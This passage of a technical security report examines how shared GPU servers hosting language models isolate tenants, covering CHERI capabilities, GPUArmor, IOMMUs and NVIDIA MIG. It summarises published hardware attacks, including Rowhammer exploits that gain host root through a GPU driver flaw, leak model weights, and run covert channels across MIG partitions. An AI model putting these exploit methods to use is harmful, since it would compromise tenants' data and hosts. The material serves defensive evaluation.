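The prototype was a single 32-bit core without caches, running on a reconfigurable chip. A 32-bit address can reach only 4 GB, half the size of the 8 GB model in an earlier section. Because CHERI barely changed the memory traffic, Naylor and colleagues expect similar results with more cores, but they did not build such a system. They also tested only protection against out-of-bounds accesses and left freed memory and untrusted code for later work. They showed that a GPU core can check capabilities with little overhead, but they did not use capabilities to isolate two tenants from each other.

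That separation would also require changes to the model server. If vLLM's table of KV-cache blocks held capabilities instead of block numbers, the threads working on A's sequence could be limited to pointers to A's blocks. But the code that fills the table could still give A the wrong block.

For comparison, the researchers rewrote their benchmarks in Rust, which checks array bounds in software. The Rust versions took 46% longer than the originals, and the bounds checks alone accounted for 34%. These results are a weak guide to software checks in general, because the port was experimental and the compiler had too little information about array sizes to remove unnecessary checks. Naylor and colleagues themselves cite an average of 6% for bounds checks in Futhark, a language designed for array programs on GPUs.

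### GPUArmor and other protection for GPU memory

GPU makers may prefer a smaller change than CHERI. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), a design from NVIDIA, leaves pointers at 64 bits and keeps their bounds in a separate table. When a program allocates memory, the system records the allocation's start, its size and a random tag in the table, and puts the same tag in unused upper bits of the pointer. The compiler adds a check before each access, and the hardware compares the address and tag with the table entry.

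Looking up entries in the table every time would be slow, but the study found that GPU programs use fewer than eight allocations at any one time. Each core therefore caches its eight most recent entries. In a simulation of a GA100 running 28 GPU programs from science, graphics and 5G decoding, the average slowdown was 2.3%. A version that needs no recompilation had a similar slowdown but weaker detection.

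When a program frees memory, GPUArmor changes the table entry so that old pointers stop working. If the system then reuses that memory for a new allocation with a new random tag, an old pointer has a 1 in 126 chance of matching that tag, so GPUArmor catches 99.2% of such errors. That is good for finding bugs but less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If the tag changes each time, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 87 attempts.

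GPUArmor also cannot protect the parts of an allocation from each other. It would probably treat vLLM's pool of KV-cache blocks as a single object and miss an access to another tenant's block. CHERI could give each block its own bounds if vLLM's developers changed the code to set them.

Two other designs solve narrower problems. The earlier GPUShield also keeps bounds in a table and slowed programs by only 0.8% on average. But Naylor and colleagues point out that a program can forge GPUShield's pointers, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues found that it can track only 128 allocations on machines with 57-bit addresses, too few for some real programs. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) records which GPU thread owns each page of thread-private memory and blocks other threads from using it. This defence covers only threads working together in one block of the same program, so it adds no protection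 between tenants running separate programs.

| Design | Test platform | Average slowdown | Main gap for a shared model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapChecker | Simulation of 19 small accelerators | 1.4% | Excludes GPUs and trusts the driver |
| CHERI-SIMT | One 32-bit GPU core | 1.6% | No tests with freed memory or untrusted code |
| GPUArmor | Simulated NVIDIA GA100 | 2.3% | Does not separate blocks within one allocation |
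| CAMI | Simulated NVIDIA Volta GPU | 1.3% | Covers only one program's private thread memory |

Each study used its own benchmarks, so the differences between these percentages mean little. None of them measured a language model serving several tenants.

### Speculative execution and hardware faults

Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the caches that an attacker can detect through timing. Critics object that capabilities govern a program's final results and may not restrict this early work.

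Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Fast and secure compartmentalisation on CHERI*, report that a CHERI research processor was safe from two variants of Meltdown. It was also safe from the Spectre variant that bypasses a bounds check, as long as the program used capabilities for all its pointers. Three other Spectre variants worked against it. They exploit wrong guesses about where a jump will go, where a function will return to, and whether a read depends on an earlier write.

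Compartments that share an address space are especially exposed to speculative-execution attacks. Many processors treat a change of address space as a security boundary, and Morello appears to clear its record of past jumps when one occurs. Processes co-located in one address space avoid that change, which saves time. In one test by Metzger and colleagues, separate address spaces took 12% more cycles. But without the change, one process could train the processor's branch predictions and so influence what another executes speculatively.

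Metzger and colleagues propose a new register in which the operating system sets the range of code that the processor may run speculatively. A jump outside the range would have to wait until the processor had confirmed it. They could not add the register to Morello's silicon, so they added a delay to their benchmarks to imitate the time needed to update it. The 6% result for CHERI compartments therefore includes only an estimate of the defence's overhead.

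Fuchs and colleagues call for broader changes. Designers would have to identify all the hidden state that compartments share, and processors could use compartment IDs to keep each compartment's state separate. The instruction-set specification would also have to guarantee limits on what speculation can reveal. Until then, operators could put tenants who distrust each other in separate address spaces and use capabilities to divide the components inside each one. They would lose some of the speed of co-location but keep the protection that existing processors provide between address spaces.

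CHERI also assumes that the hardware stores and checks capabilities correctly. In a master's thesis, *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, using an emulator to flip bits in capabilities or make the processor skip a check. One or two precisely placed faults were enough to allow a buffer overflow, the use of freed memory or control over which code ran next.

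These numbers are minimums, because real attackers cannot place faults so exactly. CHERI's threat model excludes physical attacks, but software can cause some faults too. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Schreyer recommends error-correcting codes for memory that holds capabilities, among other defences. Schreyer also found that CHERI makes attacks harder, since none of them worked without a fault.

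### Pointers to freed memory

The tokenizer in this example could also keep its capability to A's buffer after A's request is finished. If the front end then reuses address 0x8000 for a request from tenant C, the old capability still has a valid tag and the right bounds, so the tokenizer can use it to read C's prompt.

The system therefore has to revoke old capabilities before it reuses memory. CheriBSD can hold freed memory in quarantine until a background program has searched for capabilities that point to it and cleared their tags. The search is reliable because the tags distinguish pointers from ordinary numbers. But Sartakov and colleagues warn that the search delays the return of memory and may lengthen the slowest requests. They avoid the problem by forbidding compartments to store capabilities or pass them on, which also limits what the compartments can share.

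The studies closest to model serving provide no evidence about the overhead of revocation. Metzger and colleagues expect it to be minimal but could not measure it, because the version of CheriBSD with co-located processes did not support revocation at the time. Cheng and colleagues leave revocation to their trusted driver.

A model server would be a demanding test because it constantly reassigns KV-cache blocks. The blocks contain numbers and no pointers, so a search for old copies of capabilities could in principle skip most of that memory. But if each block had its own capability, the server would still have to wait for old copies of that capability to disappear before reassigning the block. When accelerator memory is nearly full, that wait could delay new requests.

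### Porting existing software

To get full protection, developers must recompile their programs so that every pointer becomes a capability. Sartakov and colleagues point out that low-level C code often turns pointers into integers and back, which CHERI restricts, and that some memory allocators keep their records just in front of each block, outside the bounds the program receives. Larger pointers also take up more space in the processor's caches.

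The amount of porting work varies widely. Naylor and colleagues had to make minor changes to one library but none to their benchmarks. Metzger and colleagues could recompile simple GPU programs, but several games and a scientific application relied on libraries that had no capability version. They therefore recorded these programs' graphics commands on an Intel computer and replayed them on Morello.

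A model server is more like the games than the simple programs, because it depends on an operating system, many libraries and a GPU driver. Only the vendor can recompile the closed parts of that driver. An operator could still convert the server gradually, since hybrid mode can confine an unmodified parser to its own region and developers can convert the code around it later.

Rewriting the parser in Rust would prevent many of the same memory errors on existing processors. Research that Naylor and colleagues cite found that Rust's bounds checks had low overheads on CPUs, though some of the tested code bypassed the checks. However, a Rust library that is malicious or uses such unchecked code can still reach the rest of the process's memory, so a parser from an untrusted supplier would need a compartment even if it were written in Rust.

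## Does an IOMMU contain a compromised accelerator?

Most of the designs described so far rely on an IOMMU to protect the host from its accelerators. This works only if the IOMMU blocks every access to memory that the operating system never gave the device, and if the memory the operating system did give it is safe to share even when an attacker controls the device. The evidence for the first condition is good, apart from some exceptions that depend mainly on configuration. The second is false for at least one widely used driver. In 2026, researchers took over a GPU, used it to write only to host memory that the IOMMU allowed, and gained full control of the host.

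### Attacks that an IOMMU stops

The recent evidence comes from Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a GPU, called GPUHammer. One flipped bit in a neural network's weights reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. GPUHammer damaged only data in the GPU's own memory, so the IOMMU was not involved.

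Two attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gained access to the host's memory through the GPU. A GPU keeps its own page tables in its own memory, separate from the IOMMU's tables in main memory. Each entry in a GPU page table gives a physical address and specifies whether that address is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An ordinary user's program could flip bits in the GPU's tables to redirect the GPU to any part of the host's memory. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier (2026) quotes a co-author of GDDRHammer calling the result "complete compromise of the machine".

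Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off. When it is on, it checks the addresses in the altered GPU page tables against its own tables, which the GPU cannot edit. This supports the first claim. So does the 2023 literature review by Tiemann and colleagues, who knew of no attack that the IOMMU hardware alone had made possible. Every attack they found resulted from a configuration mistake or a software flaw. For example, a malicious device could add entries to the IOMMU's tables at start-up, before the machine's firmware activated the IOMMU.

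The more common problem is probably that nobody has turned the IOMMU on. Schneier reports that it is off by default in BIOS settings. Operators who use passthrough normally have to turn it on, but containers can use a GPU without it, so an operator who shares GPUs through containers may never notice that it is off.

### How GPUBreach got past one

GPUBreach (Lin et al., University of Toronto, 2026) begins much like GDDRHammer and GeForge. An unprivileged program ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. It flipped a bit in one of its own page-table entries so that the entry pointed to another page of page tables. The program could then edit its own mappings and read or write anything in the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to copy secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and showed that it could also leak a language model's weights.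 By changing one branch in a mathematics library, they cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

On the host, the IOMMU limited the GPU to pages that the driver had mapped for it. Some of those pages hold a queue of messages between the driver and the GPU's management processor. The driver read a count from this queue and copied that many elements into a buffer without checking that they would fit. When the compromised GPU supplied a false count, the driver wrote past the end of the buffer and overwrote pointers in memory that the GPU could not reach. The researchers used those pointers to change a value elsewhere in the kernel, which gave their program root privileges, and so full rights over the machine.

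The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. The GPU wrote only to pages it had permission to write, and the harmful write came from the CPU, whose accesses an IOMMU does not check.

Lin and colleagues found similar weaknesses elsewhere in the driver. The GPU reports memory faults through another shared buffer, and the driver reads more than a dozen of its fields without checking their values. The developers had written checks for some of these fields, but included them only in debugging builds, not in the released driver.

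The host part of the attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and did not depend on the GPU model. The researchers saw no bit flips on a laptop GPU or on the L4, a server GPU, but when they simulated the flips, the rest of the attack still worked. An attacker who took over a server GPU in some other way, such as through a firmware flaw, might therefore be able to exploit the same driver bugs.

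The paper demonstrates the full attack only on a card with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory, and with error correction off. Running without error correction is realistic for this class of card, since the paper reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards that way by default. The largest server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. The paper did not test MIG or virtual GPUs, and it lists the result for MIG and for confidential computing as unknown. The attack also requires unified virtual memory, which moves pages between the CPU and GPU automatically, so it does not work where that feature is off, as it is for virtual GPUs that take turns on one chip.

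On 11 November 2025, Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack, and they later told Google, AWS and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

### Where the driver runs

GPUBreach gave the attacker control of the operating system that ran the GPU driver. In the experiment, and in any deployment that shares GPUs between containers, the driver runs on the host. With passthrough, it runs in the tenant's own virtual machine, so the same attack would make the tenant root there, which a customer who rents a virtual machine usually is already. The IOMMU would still keep the GPU out of every other tenant's memory. Nobody has tested this directly. Some of the cloud GPUs in the Toronto group's later experiments were attached to virtual machines, but those experiments did not test whether an attacker could break out of them.

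The illustrative server with eight tenants and four accelerators shows how much this matters. Let r be the yearly probability that an attacker takes over one accelerator, which serves two tenants. Let s be the probability that the attacker can then go on to take over the shared driver, which exposes all eight. Then

**expected loss with a shared driver = 4 × r × (2 × (1 − s) + 8 × s) = 8r + 24rs**

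If r is 1%, an invented figure, the loss is 0.08 + 0.24s tenants a year. Without an IOMMU, s is close to 1 and the loss is about 0.32. An IOMMU with a flawless driver would reduce the loss to 0.08. With a driver like the one in GPUBreach, s may still be close to 1, in which case the IOMMU helps very little. With one accelerator per tenant and passthrough, each of eight accelerators has a probability of r/2 and one victim, so the loss is 4r, or 0.04. Driver flaws hardly affect that figure because each copy of the driver serves only one tenant.

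Attackers could still try to exploit the hypervisor's code for handling the device, or leave altered firmware for the next tenant. Encrypting the link between a confidential virtual machine and the GPU does not protect the virtual machine from a compromised GPU, because its driver still reads what the GPU writes.

### Thunderclap and the first repairs

Thunderclap, a 2019 study that Lin and colleagues cite, had already demonstrated this kind of attack with a custom-built device that posed as an ordinary peripheral. Once plugged into a computer, the device could exploit operating system flaws through DMA, even with the IOMMU on.

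Operating-system makers responded mainly by protecting external ports. Microsoft added IOMMU protection for devices on Thunderbolt, a fast external connection, in Windows 10 version 1803. Linux 5.0 did the same and closed an IOMMU bypass described in the next part of this section. Apple fixed the specific flaw that Thunderclap had used to gain root access on macOS.

These changes dealt with strangers' devices but did little about a GPU that the operator had bought and installed. Developers of that GPU's driver could assume that the hardware behaved as its maker intended. Thunderclap also required physical access, whereas GPUBreach turns the GPU already in the server into the malicious device, and any user who can run a program on that GPU can attempt the attack.

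### GPUThor and error correction

Operators could defend against the first GPU Rowhammer attacks with error-correcting code (ECC). NVIDIA said in a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". On these workstation cards, ECC seems to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. The early attacks flipped so few bits that two almost never fell in the same group.

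*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this safety margin depended on weak attacks. Memory chips detect rows of cells that a program activates unusually often and refresh the rows next to them. Attackers add decoy rows so that the chip refreshes the wrong places. Earlier GPU attacks put as much effort into the decoys as into the rows that caused the damage, while GPUThor concentrates on the damaging rows. With ECC off, it produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. GPUHammer had produced 16 and GDDRHammer 758.

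With that many flips, some fall close together. Across the four cards, still with ECC off, 387 groups of 16 bytes had two flipped bits and two groups had three. Three flips are especially dangerous because, when ECC is on, error correction treats them as a single error. It changes a fourth bit and reports success, and the program continues with wrong data.

The researchers next turned ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000 because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. They hammered four of the card's memory banks and recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, plus one triple flip that it missed. The results differed for the two kinds of error:

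- **Two flips.** The GPU detects the error, but its programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. That was long enough to gain root on the host when the IOMMU was off. The researchers did not manage it with the IOMMU on.
- **Three flips.** Nothing stops the program, so the researchers could reuse the GPUBreach method. They gained root with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

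The attack on a machine with both protections therefore rests on a single triple flip on one card. This shows that the combination can fail but gives little idea of how often an attacker would find a usable flip. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers gained root with ECC on all four cards, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

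| Attack | Error correction | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not involved | Damaged a model's weights |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, two flips | On | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, three flips | On | On | Control of the host, from one error |

ECC still makes the attack much slower. Without ECC, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes on the A6000 from start to finish. With ECC, it took about four days to find usable flips and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack, roughly 5,000 times as long overall. An operator has a good chance of noticing something in four days, but a tenant can easily rent a card for that long.

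Detecting memory errors does not keep the GPU available. On the A6000, hammering caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud server taking 18 minutes to recover would be down 22.7% of the time. After nine such errors in one memory bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective and eligible for replacement. The IOMMU does not affect this attack, which happens entirely within the GPU.

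New NVIDIA guidance from August 2026 recommends using ECC and an IOMMU together, along with monitoring, and says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host, according to the research-computing consortium OSG (2026). That is correct for the two-flip attack, GDDRHammer and GeForge, but too reassuring about GPUBreach and the three-flip attack, where the attackers gained root with the IOMMU on. OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fully fix the hardware weakness. But a driver that checked its inputs could close the route from the GPU to the host that GPUBreach and the three-flip attack used.

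### Pages, cached translations and shared caches

Careful driver code would not remove three other limits, which come from the way IOMMUs and PCI Express work.

An IOMMU grants access to whole pages. If a driver shares a 512-byte structure on a 4,096-byte page, the device can also reach the other 3,584 bytes. Tiemann and colleagues note that this can leak secrets or let a malicious device inject code, depending on what else is on the page. On a 2 MB page, the same structure would expose almost 2.1 million other bytes. Large pages speed up address translation, but this exposure makes them much better suited to a virtual machine's whole memory than to a driver's small buffers.

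Drivers can avoid this by giving each structure its own page. A thousand 512-byte structures take up about 0.5 MB when packed together and 4.1 MB on separate pages, a small difference on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Hardware that checks exact byte ranges, such as the CapChecker, doesn't need the extra memory. But it would not have stopped GPUBreach, because the driver had shared the message queue on purpose.

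The second limit is more serious because it also undermines the first claim. PCI Express includes Address Translation Services (ATS), which let a device request a translation from the IOMMU in advance and cache the result. The device then sends requests with physical addresses and marks them as "translated", so the IOMMU doesn't spend time translating them again. But Tiemann and colleagues point out that a malicious device can mark any request this way and so bypass the IOMMU's translation and isolation. Linux 5.0 closed this bypass for Thunderbolt devices.

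It is unclear how much this matters for GPUs. An attacker who builds a device can mark requests at will, but on a GPU the hardware presumably sets the mark, so an attacker who controls only the GPU's memory may not be able to forge it. An attacker who controls the firmware might have more success. Operators who do not need ATS can avoid the risk by turning it off, though the IOMMU will then have more translations to do.

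The third limit is that devices behind the same IOMMU share a translation cache (IOTLB), which leaks information even when no device reads memory it shouldn't. Tiemann and colleagues used a programmable accelerator card to fill part of this cache with their own translations, waited, and then timed their next accesses. A slow access meant that a neighbouring device had evicted one of their translations. This way, they recorded the activity of a network card and of a database running on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. They also sent hidden messages from one device to another.

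Such traces show when a neighbour uses certain addresses, which reveals much less than reading its memory would. The attack also works only between devices that share an IOMMU. The test server had two CPUs with four IOMMUs each, and the researchers had to move their card to a particular slot to observe the GPU. An operator with a similar server could put each tenant's accelerator behind a separate IOMMU, at least until network and storage cards needed the remaining slots.

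Sharing the cache also causes delays. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* measured them on an embedded Arm board, where the cache nearest to the devices held only 64 translations. Competition from another device made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. Large transfers slowed down less because the wait for a translation was a smaller part of their total time. In a model server, loading weights is a large transfer, while commands and new tokens are small ones. Tenants might therefore notice the delay during generation, but an embedded board is a poor guide to how large the delay would be on a server.

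### What a driver would have to check

Defenders of the IOMMU can fairly reply that GPUBreach exploited ordinary programming errors, which developers can fix. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted, copying the data to a private buffer and checking every value before using it.

The order of these steps matters because the GPU can change a count in shared memory after the driver checks it and before the driver reads it again. The DMARacer tool has found flaws of this kind in existing drivers. Copying the count into private memory before checking it prevents this, but the driver also has to limit how much it copies. In GPUBreach, the overflow happened while the driver was copying messages into a private buffer.

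Each check takes the CPU very little time, but finding every place that needs one is hard in a driver whose developers assumed the GPU could be trusted. Parts of NVIDIA's driver are closed, so outsiders can't do all of this work. Capabilities could catch mistakes that the developers miss. If the buffer in GPUBreach had carried its own bounds, a CHERI processor would have stopped the copy at its end.

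Separation would also help inside the GPU, because GPUBreach needed page tables next to memory that the attacker controlled. NVIDIA's driver keeps its first page tables well away from user data, but once that region is full, it puts new ones in the same pool as everyone's data. Always keeping the two apart would make the attack much harder. Another option is to avoid small pages. The attacker would then need 16 to 256 times as much GPU memory, which is more than most GPUs have, but some transfers between CPU and GPU could have up to 256 times the latency.

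Error correction belongs in the same set of defences. On these cards it takes 6.25% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. Operators can also use it as a warning, because a sudden rise in corrected errors may mean that someone is hammering the memory. Lin and colleagues caution that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so operators have to watch it from the start.

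These measures would probably defeat GPUBreach as published, but a compromised GPU could still do harm through a single missed field. An operator whose tenants distrust each other can reduce the damage from such a mistake by also moving the driver into each tenant's virtual machine.

### A test for data-centre GPUs

None of these experiments shows whether an attacker can take over the GPUs that run most large models. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tried GPUThor on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and the A30, which has HBM. They searched 1 GB of memory on each, which would have been ample if those cards were as vulnerable as the four workstation models. But they had designed their access patterns around the defences in one kind of memory, and they say that other cards may need more sophisticated patterns.

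The A100 and later server GPUs also have the error containment described earlier, which makes it harder to shut down other tenants. But these GPUs use the same basic kind of error correction, so Lin and colleagues expect that three flips in one group would still go unnoticed, though they have not produced such flips on any of them.

A useful test would examine the takeover and the containment separately. For the takeover, testers would look for bit flips on current GPUs such as the H100 and B200, with error correction on and with patterns designed for HBM. Cards can differ, so testers would need many of them. If 5% of a model's cards were vulnerable, they would have to examine 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable card. The Toronto group planned to publish its code on 15 November 2026, which should help others start.

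To test containment, testers would assume that an attacker had already taken over the GPU, as Lin and colleagues did when they simulated bit flips on the L4. They would turn on the IOMMU in strict mode and install the current driver. They would change every value in host memory that the GPU can write, including while the driver was reading it, and watch for any access outside the intended buffers. They would also have the GPU send requests marked as "translated" for memory it had never been given access to.

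The containment test should cover a driver shared by containers, a driver inside a virtual machine with passthrough, and NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, because a failure in each exposes different people. One reproducible escape to the host would show that the configuration does not contain a compromised accelerator. Finding no escape would be weaker evidence and would apply only to the driver and firmware versions tested. NVIDIA is best placed to run the test because it has the source code and can load test firmware onto its own GPUs, but tenants would have more reason to believe the result if an outside laboratory repeated it.

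## Do hardware partitions separate tenants on one chip?

An IOMMU cannot keep two tenants apart inside the same GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is supposed to do that by dividing the chip into separate instances.

Such a partition can fail in two ways. A program in one instance can read or write another tenant's memory directly, or it can infer information about that tenant from hardware they share, usually by timing its own operations. The second kind of leak is a side channel if the attacker only observes the victim's normal activity, and a covert channel if a program inside the victim's instance, such as a trojan hidden in a machine-learning library, sends data out on purpose.

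In all the attacks on MIG described below, the attacker infers information about a neighbour and never reads its prompts or weights directly. GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack in the previous section, gained direct access to all of a GPU's memory, but the researchers did not test it with MIG on. The lack of published direct-access attacks on MIG is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of safety.

### A translation cache that MIG left undivided

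A GPU caches recent address translations, much as an IOMMU does. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that MIG did not divide the last level of this cache on NVIDIA's A30 and A100 GPUs, although NVIDIA had promised each instance "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system".

Reading memory took less than 850 clock cycles when the translation was in the cache and usually more than 1,250 when it was not. A sender could push the receiver's translations out of one part of the cache to signal a 0 and out of another part to signal a 1. The receiver, in a different instance from the sender, read the message by timing its own memory accesses.

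The researchers tried this on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, where they got three of their own accounts onto a single A100. The channel carried about 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. The rate was 25,000 bits per second when the sender's instance was also training an image model.

The same researchers also built a side channel that identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was starting, with 100% accuracy, because each framework loads models and data in a distinctive way. After start-up, programs rarely need the last level of the cache, because the earlier levels cover up to 64 GB of memory and no instance had more than 40 GB. An attacker would therefore learn much less from a model that was already running.

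Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no update on the investigation when they published. NVIDIA has since said that its next generation, Hopper, mitigates this leak.

### Memory barriers on Hopper

In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues examined MIG on the H100, a Hopper GPU. They ran ordinary reads and writes in one instance and found no effect on the cache of another, so the cache partition worked as NVIDIA said it would.

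Memory barriers were the exception. These instructions make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On the H100, barriers in one instance slowed a certain kind of read in another by about 0.7%, which is tiny but steady enough to detect.

A language model can be identified this way because the H100 issues barriers whenever a program launches a piece of work on the GPU. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, involved about 19,000 launches. The timing of these launches depends on the model and on whether it is processing the prompt or generating the answer. The researchers recorded 300 traces from each of 20 models and could then identify which model produced a new trace with about 94% accuracy. For GPT-Neo, they could also determine the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens 97.4% of the time.

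The length attack assumes the victim handles one request at a time. When a server batches several requests, an attacker may see when answers end but can't reliably match each length to a prompt. Batching protects large shared model servers more than it protects MIG tenants, who are more likely to run a small model with few users.

The side channel failed on the A100 and A30 because these older GPUs do not issue barriers at each launch. A newer generation had mitigated the leak through the translation cache but was more exposed to this side channel.

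All instances also share the PCI Express connection to the host. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used competition for its bandwidth to build covert and side channels across MIG instances without administrator rights. But a model that fits entirely in GPU memory sends little data over this connection while answering requests, so the method reveals much less about such a model.

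### Page migration on Grace Hopper

On NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module (GH200), the GPU can directly use the CPU's main memory, which helps when a KV cache outgrows the GPU's own memory. Hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB range of main memory. When a counter reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which copies the 64 KB page the GPU just used into GPU memory, where access is faster.

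In *PAGE404*, published in October 2026, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh investigated whether this feature leaks information between tenants. The tenants had separate containers and MIG instances but shared a kernel-mode driver. The researchers call this the strongest separation available on the module, because NVIDIA's virtual GPUs do not support Arm machines. They found that the tenants also shared a single pool of 256 counters.

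An experiment revealed the shared pool of counters. A program in one instance accessed a page 254 times and paused while a program in a second instance accessed many pages of its own. The first program then accessed its page twice more, which should have moved the page to GPU memory. Whether MIG was on or off, the move usually failed if the second program had used more than about 360 to 380 pages, because the hardware had reassigned the first program's counter.

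The researchers built two covert channels:

- **Through the counters.** The sender takes over the receiver's counter to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0. The receiver checks whether its page has moved. This carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when it used two sets of counters.
- **Through the driver.** The sender keeps the driver busy, so the receiver's page takes longer to move. This carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only about half of the attempts succeeded.

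They also used both shared parts as side channels:

| Shared part | What the attacker tried to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counters | Which of 10 GPU workloads was running | 94% correct |
| Driver | Which of 25 GPU sample programs was running | 94% correct |
| Driver | Which of 25 CPU benchmarks was running | 89% correct |
| Driver | Which of 20 language models was running | 94% correct |
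| Driver | How many tokens a model had processed | Mean error of 4.6 tokens |

The CPU result is surprising because the victim does not need to use the GPU. Programs that allocate and release main memory can delay the driver's work, and the attacker detects this.

These accuracy figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker always chose from a list of programs it had already recorded. When the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, it identified the language model 72% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. For the test with 10 workloads, they had to modify the programs to use main memory, because the counters would not reveal a program that keeps its data in GPU memory.

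The token estimate is the least convincing result for a real server. It comes from 20 prompts to one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which handled one request at a time and took about 39 seconds to generate 128 tokens. At that speed, an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. In the confidential-computing tests described earlier, vLLM took 4.5 milliseconds per step. If the attacker's timing were no more precise on such a server, the error would be roughly 300 tokens.

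### How long a secret takes to send

At 8,500 bits per second, a 1-megabyte secret (8 million bits) takes just under 16 minutes to leak, and a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds. The 8 GB of weights in an earlier example would take 87 days, so these channels are much better suited to stealing keys and prompts than whole models.

The receiver also has to correct errors, which requires sending extra bits. Gu, Levine and colleagues account for this with a standard formula, in which e is the share of bits that arrive wrong:

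**usable rate = raw rate × (1 − H(e))**

**H(e) = −e × log₂(e) − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)**

For the counter channel, e is 0.015 and H(e) is about 0.11, so the usable rate is about 7,500 bits per second. Applying the formula to all the channels gives a fairer comparison:

| Channel | Usable bits per second | Time to send 1 megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Translation cache, A100 | 30,600 | 4 minutes |
| Migration counters, one set | 7,500 | 18 minutes |
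| Migration counters, two sets | 11,100 | 12 minutes |
| Migration delay in the driver | 6,100 | 22 minutes, if the attempt succeeds |
| Memory barriers, H100 | 1,570 | 85 minutes |

The times are approximate because they assume ideal error correction, and some of the errors were lost or repeated bits rather than wrong ones.

A covert channel works only if the attacker already has a program in the victim's instance. If that program can reach the internet, it has much faster ways to send data out. The channel matters most to tenants who have cut off network access to protect their secrets, because the program can still use it to leak data.

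### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. Its reasons were that the leakage is coarse and that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips.

The researchers answer that their attacks do not require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection, and that tenants on machines with several GH200 modules can still delay each other through the driver. Their measurements support this, since most of the migration delay came from queues and locks in the driver, and the counter-based attack depends on the counters rather than a shared connection.

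NVIDIA's rule does help against a different attack. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a covert channel in which one program slows another's transfers over a shared NVLink connection between GPUs. The rule might also cover the link between the GH200's own CPU and GPU, which is a form of NVLink. In that case, untrusted tenants should not share a GH200 at all. This would prevent the attacks between instances on one module, but it would also limit MIG on the GH200 to tenants who trust each other, which is much less than NVIDIA promises in its general description of MIG.

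The side channels can fairly be called coarse because they reveal the model or the length of an answer but not the text. The covert channels, however, can send any data the trojan can read.

The difference affects the estimate for the illustrative server, where eight tenants use two MIG instances on each of four accelerators. An earlier section gave the loss from failed partitions as 8g. Let d be the yearly probability that a tenant gains direct access to its neighbour's memory on a given accelerator, and i the probability that it uses a side channel instead. Let w be the harm from the side channel as a share of the harm from full disclosure. Then

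**expected loss from failed partitions = 8 × (d + w × i)**

If i is 20% and w is 1%, both invented figures, side channels add 0.016 tenants a year, which is small compared with the 0.12 from other causes when the tenants use containers. A tenant whose choice of model is a trade secret would use a much higher w. Covert channels need no separate term because the formula already counts a tenant whose own software is compromised.

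NVIDIA's replies to other researchers suggest that owners of existing GPUs are unlikely to get much help. The company told Gu, Levine and colleagues that stronger isolation in its Blackwell generation weakens the barrier signal, but it gave no details of any plan to mitigate the leak on Hopper. The researchers tested only Hopper and the older Ampere generation, so their results do not show how much of the signal remains on Blackwell.

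### Dividing the counters

The most direct remedy for the counter leak is to give each instance its own counters. The pool already consists of eight sets of 32, so seven instances could have one set each. This would probably require new hardware.

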